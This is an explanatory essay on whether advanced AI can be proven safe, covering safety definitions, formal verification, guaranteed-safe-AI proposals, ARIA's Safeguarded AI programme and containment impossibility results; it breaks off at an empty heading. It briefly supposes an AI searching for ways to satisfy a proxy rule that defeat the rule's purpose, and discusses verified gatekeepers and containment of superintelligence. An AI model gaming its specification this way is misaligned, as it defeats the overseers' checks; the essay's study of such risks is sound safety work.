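# Can an AI system be proven safe, or only made safer? Guarantees, tolerable failure and the comparison with dog breeds

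## What it means to call a system safe

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers disagree about how sure people should be that a very powerful AI system is safe before using it. Some say people should be certain, because a single failure could do enormous damage. Others reply that no technology has ever met that standard, and that bridges, aircraft and medicines all came into use with some chance of failure.

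In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues write that the risks of advanced AI create a need for safety guarantees, and that even small failure rates can have catastrophic consequences. Conn (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected researchers' views on a principle that AI systems should be safe, and "verifiably so" where feasible. Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, said this demand might be impossible to meet if "verifiably" means mathematical proof. If it means only that someone has shown a good outcome to be most likely, he said, that may be too little where a small risk of catastrophe remains.

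Some of this quarrel is about the facts and some of it is about the word "safe", which people use for several different claims.

### Hazard, risk and specification

Engineers have a settled vocabulary for safety. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, for people who write product standards. The guide defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the height of a household stepladder's top step.

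Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something goes wrong, and whether they can avoid or limit the harm when it does. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a household climbs the ladder 1,000 times a year, that a step gives way once in a million climbs, and that half of those failures injure someone. The expected number of injuries is then 1,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/2 = 0.0005 a year, or an average of one every 2,000 years. This figure doesn't include severity, and a broken neck is a much greater risk than an equally likely sprained wrist.

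A specification is an exact statement of what a system must and must not do. The ladder's specification might require every step to bear 150 kilograms for an hour, at any temperature between −10 and 40 degrees, without bending by more than a few millimetres. Verification checks the ladder against that statement, while validation checks whether it serves its users' purpose. A ladder can pass verification and fail validation if every step holds its load in the laboratory but the buyers are decorators who carry heavy tins up it on uneven ground. Engineers can verify some systems with mathematics instead of physical tests. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, define formal verification as using mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies its requirements.

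With these terms in hand, three claims that often pass under the one word come apart.

| Claim | What it means | Said of the ladder |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely safe | The system will never cause the specified harm, under any circumstances | Nobody will ever fall because of this ladder |
| Tolerably safe | The risk of the specified harm is below a level that people have accepted for a stated use | For household jobs within the load limit, injuries are rarer than the accepted rate |
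| Safer | The risk is lower than that of a named alternative or earlier version | Steps give way less often than on last year's model |

One counterexample disproves a claim of absolute safety, and counterexamples are easy to find for a ladder, such as ice under its feet, a corroded hinge or two people on the same step. A claim of tolerable safety depends on a stated use and a level of risk that someone has accepted, neither of which can be found by examining the ladder. "Safer" requires only a comparison, so a ladder that collapses half as often as a very dangerous one is safer but may still be very dangerous.

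The difference between "safer" and "tolerably safe" matters in the debate over self-driving cars. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier (2025) quotes an objector who is unmoved by statistics showing that human drivers would have killed and injured people anyway. The objector points out that a drug company whose trial of a cancer treatment harms a patient cannot avoid the rules by saying that people would have died of cancer in the meantime. Schneier finds both the objection and the statistical argument compelling, and expects public policy to be hard to work out.

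### Freedom from intolerable risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, based on the "current values of society". The first edition defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". The meaning has barely changed, since the present edition treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms. ISO and IEC confirmed the guide again in July 2025.

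A claim of tolerable safety accepts that some risk remains. ISO/IEC Guide 51 states that every product has hazards and therefore some residual risk, meaning the risk left after people have taken measures to reduce it. It describes the public's understanding of "safe" as protection from all hazards as a mistake. It advises writers of standards to avoid the word where they can, and to prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", because readers are likely to take "safety" as an assurance that no risk exists.

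On this definition, a system is either safe or not, even though risk comes in degrees. The chance of a fall rises with every kilogram on the ladder, but at any given load the risk is either within the tolerable level or above it. Whether the ladder counts as safe can also change without any change to the ladder, because people's values shift or a cheap improvement becomes available. ISO/IEC ask for the tolerable level to be reviewed as technology and knowledge advance. The definition also covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", so a manufacturer who knows that people stand on the top step must take those falls into account.

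The guide's formal definition of safety covers all intolerable risk, whether or not anyone has noticed it. Its advice on usage, a page later, explains "safe" as protection from *recognised* hazards that are likely to cause harm. Suppose a ladder's paint slowly poisons its users in a way that no chemist has yet discovered. The ladder is already unsafe under the formal definition, but under the usage advice it becomes unsafe only when someone discovers the hazard. This difference seldom matters much for ladders, since most of what can go wrong with them is familiar, but it matters a good deal for a technology whose users keep finding new ways for it to fail.

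The definition is compatible with the demanding view of AI, because Guide 51 sets no numerical limit on risk. A society could decide to tolerate only a tiny probability of some catastrophes, or none. The IEC adds, in its vocabulary for electrical energy storage, that people should define intolerable risk case by case. Someone can therefore use the same definition to demand near-certainty about a powerful AI system and to accept an ordinary ladder as safe. But the definition requires a context, and AI fits that requirement badly.

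Janků and colleagues observe that for most technologies an industry standard defines concretely what counts as "safe enough", and that such standards suit products with one job. A single general-purpose model, however, may act as an aircraft designer or a drug tester depending on its instructions. They compare this to a pencil that could turn into a gun, which no theatre would let anyone bring in. They propose basing the standard on what a system can do rather than on its intended use. By their reasoning, a drone built for family photographs deserves the same scrutiny as a military one if it can lift heavy payloads.

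Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, draws nearly the opposite lesson. As summarised by Berkman Klein Center (2026), he argues that talk of "AI safety" treats the technology as a system when it is a component of one, and he advises people to stop waiting for safe AI and build safe systems. In the same way, people judge the safety of a ladder rather than of the aluminium in it. This approach works well when one builder controls everything around the component, as a car maker does, but less well when a model goes into thousands of products whose makers its developer has never met. The developer then has no single system to examine, so it becomes reasonable to ask what the model could do in the worst of those products.

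### Manheim's argument

David Manheim (2023), in *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, argued that nobody can call a system safe without having said what would make it unsafe, a step that comes before comparing any risk with a threshold. He was writing on LessWrong, a web forum where AI risk has long been discussed, and his criticism was aimed at people outside the field who call language models safe.

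Manheim's argument starts from verification, which means checking something against a requirement. The check is meaningful only if the system could fail it, so there must be at least an implicit requirement for what the system must and must not do. His example is a metal rod. A manufacturer may rate it for a certain weight, length of time and temperature range, and engineers can test each of these. If the rod bends too far under its load, it fails. The same rod can be acceptable in one temperature range and unacceptable in another, and whether it passes for a particular job depends on the requirements of the larger thing it goes into.

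Language models, he continued, had nothing comparable. Their uses were varied and uncertain, people were still finding new classes of failure, and no specification set out where the models could or could not be used. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find its faults, covers many known kinds of failure but measures them against no agreed standard. Manheim concluded that until a standard exists, it is wrong to call such models "partly safe" or "good enough for consumer use", and meaningless to explore or verify their safety. He also argued that a model is unsafe if a company releases it without a statement of its safe uses, a check against a relevant standard and a warning against other uses.

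The demand for a stated claim has some support elsewhere. When a US government consultation asked what role courts, legislatures and rulemaking bodies should play, the software security company Trail of Bits said they should only assess claims that developers have already specified and can answer for, and supply arguments about the system's evaluation and risks. John Havens, an executive director at the engineering association IEEE, gave Conn a practical argument for something similar. Two people who disagree about what "safe" means can still look at the same checklist, and one of them can ask why it stops at item ten, whereas a bare assurance of safety gives a critic nothing specific to question.

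Writing the checklist is harder for AI than for rods. One of Manheim's readers noted that safety in construction ordinarily means "doesn't collapse", which engineers can break down into the strength of beams, whereas a system that works in language could contribute to almost any kind of harm. Manheim answered that construction standards also cover radon, air quality and fire exits, so a long and varied list is no excuse for having none. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, told Conn that as AI advances, it becomes less clear what the constraints should be and easier to forget an important one. A system can then meet every requirement in its specification and still be unsafe. Two years after Manheim's post, the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) noted progress in guidance but still found a need for new standards, regulations and testing methods.

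### Bears, rods and what anyone knows

The readers who replied to Manheim mostly disputed the step from "no standard" to "unsafe". One pointed out that no standard exists for whether a grizzly bear is safe. People have only advice on how to behave near one and some knowledge of what grizzlies tend to do, yet they can talk sensibly about when a bear is dangerous. The same reader argued that a simple web page is not unsafe just because its maker published no specification for it.

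Manheim replied that anyone who expects a bear to do serious harm already has a clear idea of how it is unsafe and a way to check. That is a fair answer, but it weakens his position, because his argument now requires only some idea of the failure in question, which is far less than a formal standard. The same reader later remarked that if a system killed 99 per cent of life on Earth over ten years, nearly everyone would call it unsafe without further specification. Manheim accepted this as an informal but concrete way of being unsafe.

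Testing without a standard can therefore still be informative. A reader of Manheim's post pointed to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit organisation that had tried to get OpenAI's model GPT-4 to do dangerous things. ARC was more likely to succeed if this was easy, so its failure is some evidence that it was hard. Manheim said that he thought such tests were a great idea and that he had never called them meaningless. That is hard to reconcile with the sentence in his post about exploration and verification, and the milder position he took in the comments is the better one.

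In another reply, a reader used his own example to argue against him. The reader imagined two identical cars with identical metal rods, one in a world with a safety standard for such rods and one in a world without. The cars are equally safe, because a standard does not strengthen the metal. A rod that meets a foolish standard may still snap. The reader still thought it would be "quite dumb" to use the rod without the standard.

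The reader who brought up the bear also told Manheim that some things are safe despite our ignorance and some are unsafe despite it. Manheim agreed. He explained that he takes anyone who calls a thing safe to be claiming knowledge, and that he was objecting to people who make that claim with no idea of what they would count as unsafe. He offered a clumsier title, to the effect that nobody can claim a system is safe in some respect unless it makes sense to claim that it is unsafe in that respect. His point was about claims of safety and left open how safe the systems themselves were.

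The exchange separates three questions: whether a system is safe, whether anyone can know that it is, and whether the evidence is enough to act on.

Once people have specified the harm, the use and the level of risk they accept, whether a system is safe is a matter of fact. A rod with a hidden crack may be unsafe on the day it leaves the factory, even if it has been certified. A clean record doesn't prove that it is safe, since a weak rod can go for years without bearing a heavy load. Under the IEC's definition, an energy storage system is in a safe state only if no conditions that might lead to intolerable risk can occur. The probability that a rod will break can describe the rate of breakage among a million rods, but for a single system of a new kind it is less clear what fact a small probability of disaster describes, and how much of it reflects the estimator's ignorance.

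A system can be safe even if the available methods cannot show that it is. For example, an inspector who cannot see inside a metal rod cannot tell whether it has internal cracks.

Whether the evidence is enough to act on also depends on the stakes and the alternatives. Someone escaping a burning house is right to climb down a ladder that nobody has inspected, but a school with other ladders to choose from would be wrong to buy that one on the same evidence. Greene's worry about a small risk of catastrophe concerns the stakes. Two people who agree on how likely an AI system is to fail can still disagree about whether to switch it on, because they may weigh the stakes or the alternatives differently.

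## What a mathematical proof of safety establishes

A mathematical proof is the strongest possible evidence for a claim, so some researchers want a proof that a powerful AI system is safe. A very small example shows what such a proof would establish.

Suppose a program controls the traffic lights at a crossroads, and its specification requires that the two roads never have a green light at the same time. The program starts with both lights red, changes one light at a time, and turns a light green only if the other is red. The requirement therefore holds at the start and no step can break it, so it holds after any sequence of steps, including those no tester would have tried.

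The conclusion is about the program. It holds for the crossroads only if the electrician connected the right lamps, the memory keeps the values the program stores, and the processor works as its manual describes. The specification also doesn't cover collisions. The engineer chose it because drivers usually stop at red, but a driver who runs the light can still cause a crash when the program works perfectly.

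Every proof of safety shows that a system meets its specification if certain assumptions are true. When the system acts on the world, these assumptions include a world model, a mathematical description of the system's environment. The guarantee is that, under those assumptions, a harm cannot occur or its probability is below a stated bound. The proof removes doubt about the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion. People still have to find out by other means whether the assumptions are true and whether the specification describes the harm they care about.

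### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) set out the best-known plan for applying such proofs to advanced AI in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. The group included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of machine learning, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They argued that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety, and that such a guarantee needs a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

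The world model has to predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output. Without a world model, a proof can only relate the AI's inputs to its outputs. For example, it could show that a drug-design system never proposes a molecule above a certain weight, but it could not rule out that the molecules would poison someone.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. At level 0, nobody writes a model, and the assumptions stay implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect. Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have proposed. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the causal model, and at level 4, someone has proved that the model is a faithful simplification of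 the laws of physics. Level 5 uses no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

Engineers already write good models by hand for some aircraft controllers, but an economy or a person is far harder to model. For people, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a model that lists what a person might do, without predicting which of those things will happen. The proof must then hold for everything on the list. This makes the guarantee stronger but the system less useful, since a car that must be safe whatever nearby pedestrians do may have to drive very slowly past every pavement.

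The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and its scale runs from 0 to 7. The examples below are invented and concern a machine that makes DNA to order.

| Level | Specification | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The machine makes whatever a customer orders |
| 1 | Human judges rely on their intuitions and preferences | A panel looks through a sample of orders |
| 2 | A rule in ordinary language, which an opaque AI interprets | "Make nothing dangerous", with a language model deciding |
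| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Never make a sequence that matches a listed pathogen |
| 4 | Formal logic, with neural networks standing in for some human concepts | Never make a "toxic" sequence, where a trained network decides what is toxic |
| 5 | AI writes the parts, and humans audit all of them | Experts check hundreds of machine-written rules about toxins and viruses |
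| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full formal definition of biological harm |
| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | The machine's output never conflicts with any human value |

Level 3 is routine in robotics, where engineers prove that a machine will avoid collisions or stay within a region. Systems that do more general work need higher levels. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, the verifier needs a very detailed world model, because the harm depends on who follows the advice and in what circumstances. Proving that it never gives advice it *believes* to be harmful requires a reliable way to read its beliefs, which is difficult with an opaque network. Engineers can substitute something easier to measure, but an AI that searches hard for ways to satisfy the substitute may find ones that defeat the purpose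 of the rule, which is a form of Goodhart's law.

The verifier, which checks the AI against the specification, is rated on a scale from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from improvised trials to automated searches that take account of the network's internal state. At levels 6 and 7, the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever. Level 8 adds a formula for the share of inputs left unchecked after a finite run. Level 9 is a proof that the probability of failure is no higher than some limit, which may be zero, and level 10 is such a proof that a person can read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

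This scheme does not require anyone to understand how the AI works internally, because a verifier can check each output and block any that lacks a proof of safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough by arguing that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 1 in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90 per cent over 1,000 steps but only 37 per cent over 10,000. A flawless proof about a long period may therefore give little assurance unless the model is extremely accurate.

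They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out elaborate and dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing, because an attacker's model only has to be good enough to make one plan work, whereas a proof needs a model that can rule out every harmful plan. The AI's knowledge might also be in a form that no human can audit.

Finally, they reply that every strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. That seems right, and it is a good reason to want a world model even where no proof is in reach, because people can dispute an assumption once someone has written it down.

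### A guarantee for a neural network

Many of the existing guarantees for neural networks concern image classifiers, which give a picture a label such as "cat" or "stop sign". Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier switch to a wrong label. Certified robustness is a proof that no change below a certain size can switch the label of a particular picture.

One way to obtain it is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a bound in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The user adds random noise to every pixel of a picture, asks the network for a label, and repeats this many times with fresh noise. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation s. If the most common label, A, has probability pA and the runner-up,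 B, has probability pB, then the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same under any change to the picture smaller than

R = (s/2)(z(pA) − z(pB))

Here z is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, so 99 per cent of a standard normal distribution lies below z(0.99). The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

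The formula comes from working out the worst case. When an attacker shifts the picture by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it, and some copies change from label A to another. The user doesn't know the shape of the region in which the network answers A, but of all the shapes that fit the known pA, the one that loses the most copies is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that shape, z(pA) falls by d/s, and by the same reasoning z(pB) can rise by at most d/s. A stays ahead as long as z(pA) − d/s is greater than z(pB) + d/s, which is true whenever d is less than R.

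If s = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, then z(pA) is 2.326 and z(pB) is −2.326, so R = 0.25 × 4.652, or about 1.16. In the worst case, a shift of 0.5 would lower the probability of A from 99 to about 91 per cent, and a shift of 1.16 would make A and B equally likely, at 50 per cent each.

In practice the user has to estimate pA from samples, so the guarantee is slightly uncertain. If 688 noisy copies all get the label A, the user can be 99.9 per cent confident that pA is at least 0.99, because a lower probability would produce that result less than once in a thousand attempts. Certifying a pA of 0.999 with the same confidence takes about 6,900 copies and raises the radius only to about 1.55.

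The proof guarantees that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can be wrong. A smoothed classifier that labels a stop sign "speed limit 80" with probability 0.99 gets the same radius of 1.16. The guarantee also does not cover larger changes, which can be ordinary. For example, a sticker that turns a patch of 10 by 10 greyscale pixels from black to white is a change of size 10. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a colour picture with 150,528 pixel values, a radius of 1.16 covers a change of only 0.003 in each value, less than one step on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255.

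### How large a network the tools can handle

Other methods analyse the network directly, without adding noise. They start from the range of values each pixel may take and calculate, layer by layer, the range of each artificial neuron's output. If a neuron computes 2x − y, with x between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. The ranges tend to become looser with every layer, because the calculation allows for combinations of values that cannot occur together. Splitting the problem into many smaller ones tightens the ranges, but this can take a very long time on a large network.

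Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) still called neural network verification "an open problem". *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) repeats the phrase and lists the sizes of the networks that competitors faced. The largest is VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some teams had already entered for the VGGNet16 problems in 2025. There were 18 of them, and in the easiest kind only one pixel could vary. These are the sizes the organisers set, and a tool may run out of time before it settles a problem.

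The difficulty of a proof depends on how many inputs vary as well as on the number of parameters. Another 2026 benchmark includes image generators with up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers vary in each problem. Where thousands of pixel values vary at once, the networks are often much smaller. One benchmark consists of two image-recognising transformers, which share the basic design of language models and have about 70,000 parameters each. The tools have to show that changing each pixel value by up to 1/255 cannot change the label. The designers kept the networks shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and the networks label only about 60 per cent of test pictures correctly. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many.

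### From the proof to the machine

Even within the competition, a proof about a network may not hold when a computer runs it. Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. A violation very close to the limit can therefore appear in one program and vanish in another. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules for such cases in 2026 and checked every claimed violation with one fixed version of the software. This makes the verdicts reproducible, but they concede that borderline verdicts still depend on the software used. The tools can also be wrong, so a team gains 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for an incorrect one.

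Ordinary software has a longer record of verification. One of its best-known successes is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs may use which memory and devices. In *seL4: Formal verification of an OS kernel* (2009), Gerwin Klein and colleagues presented a computer-checked proof that the kernel's roughly 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. They stated that the proof assumes the correctness of the compiler that turns C into machine instructions, the hand-written assembly code, the code that starts the machine, the management of the processor's caches, and the hardware. Later work extended the proof to the compiled program on some processors, so the compiler no longer had to be assumed correct there.

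These assumptions have stood up well in practice. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme in which attackers made sustained attempts to compromise real systems, including a manned helicopter, that had verified components. Ammann recalls in *Safeguarded AI* that the verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks.

Hardware can still behave in ways that a correct proof rules out. Memory chips pack their cells so closely that activity in one can disturb its neighbours, and an attack called rowhammer exploits this. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who do not themselves demand a proof of safety, describe the attack in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A program that cannot write to cell 2 rapidly changes cells 1 and 3 on either side of it, and the electromagnetic disturbance alters cell 2.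 A proof from the circuit diagram that the program cannot change cell 2 would still be valid for the diagram, but the chip behaves differently.

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have defeated verified systems in this way. As a remedy, they cite Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's proposal to extend the proofs to the physical level, using sensors, memory and processors that have their own physics-based proofs. The proofs would then rest on assumptions about the laws of physics, which are very secure, and about the manufacture of each chip, which are less secure.

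Other failures occur at the edges of the verified code. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Pedro Fonseca and colleagues, 2017) examined three such systems, which let several computers work as one. It found 16 bugs, including some that crashed servers or returned wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the routines that handle files and network messages. Others were in the specifications or the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered, which is good evidence that the proofs worked and that users of a verified system should look for errors in its assumptions.

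### The floor under a proved bound

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), worked out what mistaken assumptions do to very small probabilities. One of their cases was the argument that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. When an argument yields a tiny probability of disaster, they pointed out, the actual risk also depends on the chance that the argument is flawed. If X is the harm and A means that all the assumptions are true, then

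P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a proof establishes that the probability of harm is at most 1 in a billion if its assumptions hold. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that an assumption is false, and a 1 in 100 chance of harm if so. (The numbers are invented.) The total risk is then about 1/1,000 × 1/100, or 1 in 100,000, since the proved bound adds almost nothing. That is 10,000 times the proved figure.

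A better proof would hardly change the result. With a proved bound of 1 in a trillion, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. To lower it, people have to become more certain of the assumptions or limit the harm when one fails, for instance with a backup that does not depend on the same assumption.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a judgement. For a processor, engineers can base it on long experience with millions of similar chips. Nobody has a comparable record for a model of how people will respond to a new kind of AI, and we might put the chance that such a model is wrong in some important way closer to 1 in 2. We could then infer very little about the total risk from the proof.

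### Zero failures or a quantified bound

Critics of guaranteed safe AI believe its assumptions will be too weak for the threats that matter most. They compare it with the computer system that helped land NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a formal tool to check the system's design exhaustively for bugs, but the check proved nothing about the physical landing or the effects of a transistor failure. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk. On those figures, removing every software bug would lower the chance of failure from 50 per cent to about 40.

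Biology is a harder case. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI hope for DNA-synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. The critics argue that proving an unfamiliar virus harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single cell, which researchers had chosen because it was unusually simple. The human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells. The data needed to start such a simulation is also missing; a map of one cubic millimetre of human brain alone took up 1.4 petabytes. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would still have to establish that the physical machine matched the one described in the proof and had no hidden defects or back doors.

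The critics also thought most advocates were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustin Martinez Suñe replied that this was inaccurate and unfair. He wrote that the approach aims for a quantifiable bound on the probability of failure, and that the specification may itself include probabilities of harm. The verifier also does not have to produce a complete formal proof, because a procedure that approaches the right bound at a known rate would count too. He added that even if the most ambitious version turns out to be impossible, researchers can still use it as a standard for judging what they have.

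He is right about the 2024 proposal, whose definition explicitly allows probabilistic bounds. But the proposal also mentions machines that "provably cannot" make certain pathogens, so the critics had some grounds for their reading. His reply also doesn't answer their main objection, because a bound of 1 in a million depends on the world model as much as a bound of zero does.

A more effective answer is to choose specifications that need less modelling. The owner of a DNA machine could have it refuse every order that does not closely match an approved list, though this would turn away many legitimate customers. Engineers could prove, without simulating a human body, that the machine follows this rule. Biologists would still have to judge whether everything on the list is harmless. Restricting the design also helps answer the objection that no program can decide whether every other program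 is safe, because engineers need to verify only the programs they have designed for verification.

### The argument about provably safe cars

Self-driving cars are a middle case, a physical system whose main dangers are well understood. One proposal builds a guarantee for them in three layers. The car's software runs on a verified kernel such as seL4. Its sensors have measured failure rates, which engineers reduce with redundancy. Between the two, a simple verified program restricts what the neural network may do, so that the car always obeys the formal driving rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

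One of these rules sets the distance that a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the front car brakes as hard as it can, and that the rear car accelerates during its reaction time and then brakes at some guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The rear car takes half a second to react, accelerating at up to 2 metres per second squared, and then brakes at 4 or more, while the front car brakes at up to 8. In the worst case, the rear car covers 10.25 metres while reacting and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The safe distance is therefore 10.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. If both cars stay within these limits, keeping the safe distance guarantees that they will not collide.

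On a wet road the rear car might brake at a rate of only 3. It would then need a gap of about 59 metres, so a car that kept to 40 metres could hit the one in front even if its sensors and its proof had no faults.

The proposal originally claimed that if everyone followed the rules, cars would have accidents only when their sensors were wrong. A critic called this plainly false, because a car can also misread the layout of a road or misjudge its braking distance. Slippery roads were another early objection. The rules also assume that pedestrians behave within certain limits, which real pedestrians sometimes don't. The proposal's defender conceded that he should have said "cause" accidents rather than "have" them, and added a list of exceptions, including pedestrians who jump into the road. He argued that nobody expects a careful human driver to avoid every collision, and that a car that never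 causes one is safe in the sense that matters on a shared road.

That specification is reasonable, but it changes the claim from whether people would get hurt to who would be at fault. Fault is also hard to formalise. If a car slides on ice that the city failed to salt, the city, the driver and the car's designer may each have been able to prevent the crash. The critic also doubted that a car could drive well with a verified gate strict enough for a useful proof.

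One participant suggested a new name, "provable safety modulo assumptions", and proposed measuring progress by how far researchers can shrink the assumptions. The defender adopted the name in his title. It is a better name, but some assumptions matter far more than others, and a short list may still contain one that is badly wrong.

### Safeguarded AI and machine-written proofs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, has backed this line of work with £59 million. Dalrymple set up its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024. It originally aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that people should use powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers.

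ARIA has since changed course. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview from November 2025, Dalrymple said he had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the programme because frontier models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities he wanted would soon arrive anyway. The £18 million set aside for that work went into software tools for modelling and proof. ARIA later dropped a planned funding round for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's page, explains that the project had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of providing AI than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, which turned out to be wrong.

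Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In her revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and that the programme will focus on making society more resilient. Its first target is security-critical software. Dalrymple had earlier suggested a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

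The new targets are much easier to specify than the safety of a general-purpose AI. A firewall has exact rules about which messages may pass, and engineers can prove that its code follows those rules without having to model human behaviour. If the programme succeeds, some of the systems that a dangerous AI might attack will be harder to break, but that won't by itself show that any AI is safe.

The change also reflects what AI can now contribute to verification. Proofs have taken a great deal of effort, which has grown steeply with the size of the system. But a proof is much easier to check than to find, and Dalrymple and colleagues estimate that a program of a few hundred lines can check one. People can therefore accept a proof from an AI they do not trust, provided they trust the checker. Dalrymple also expects a checker to be harder to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to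 cover every case, including those the tests leave out.

AI is also already writing verification tools. The runner-up in the 2026 neural network competition was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. A year earlier, established research tools took all the top places. An AI-written tool calls for more caution than a machine-written proof, because a mistake in the tool could produce a false guarantee unless something else checks its answers.

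Even when proofs become easier to produce, they still depend on their assumptions. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will come to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will need to audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases. She also lists unsolved problems, including how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in front of them, and how far people can rely on the AI agents that do the work. The programme's 2026 call for funding had two tracks, one for teams that build and verify security-critical components and one for adversarial evaluation.

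## Whether a full guarantee is impossible in principle

Some researchers argue that nobody could guarantee the safety of a powerful AI, however good the tools for proof became. They appeal to theorems about what computers can decide, the need to check whatever does the checking, the possibility that an AI will rewrite itself, and the difficulty of stating exactly what people want. Such an argument might show that no system can be absolutely safe, that nobody can put a bound on the risk, or only that no single test works for every system. The best-known theorems show only the last of these, so people may still be able to prove many particular systems safe.

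### The halting problem and harm

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. Computer scientists call this question the halting problem, and they call it undecidable because no such procedure exists.

Suppose a program D could read the code of any program and always predict correctly whether it will stop. A programmer could then write a program G that runs D on G's own code, goes into an endless loop if D predicts that G will stop, and stops if D predicts that G will run for ever. D is wrong about G either way, so D cannot exist.

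Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to almost every question about what programs do. If some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no procedure can sort all programs correctly into the two groups. For example, no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it ever outputs the number 7. The theorem covers only behaviour, so it is still easy to check whether a program has fewer than 100 lines.

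In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016, published in a journal in 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this reasoning to harm. They imagined a perfect harm detector, which reads any program and its input and reports whether running it will harm people. They then described a program called HaltHarm, which runs another program, T, in isolation and does something harmful once T has finished. HaltHarm harms people if T stops, and only then, so running the harm detector on HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so there can be no perfect harm detector.

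To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, including HaltHarm. They also define containment strictly, requiring a controller to stop the machine whenever it would harm people and let it run otherwise. They conclude that no program can do this.

A controller can prevent all harm by blocking every program. It can also do so by blocking only the programs that lack a proof of harmlessness, which lets some useful programs through. Neither approach meets the definition, because both sometimes block a harmless program. The theorem is therefore compatible with a cautious controller, but it shows that such a controller must block some harmless programs.

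### Two loops

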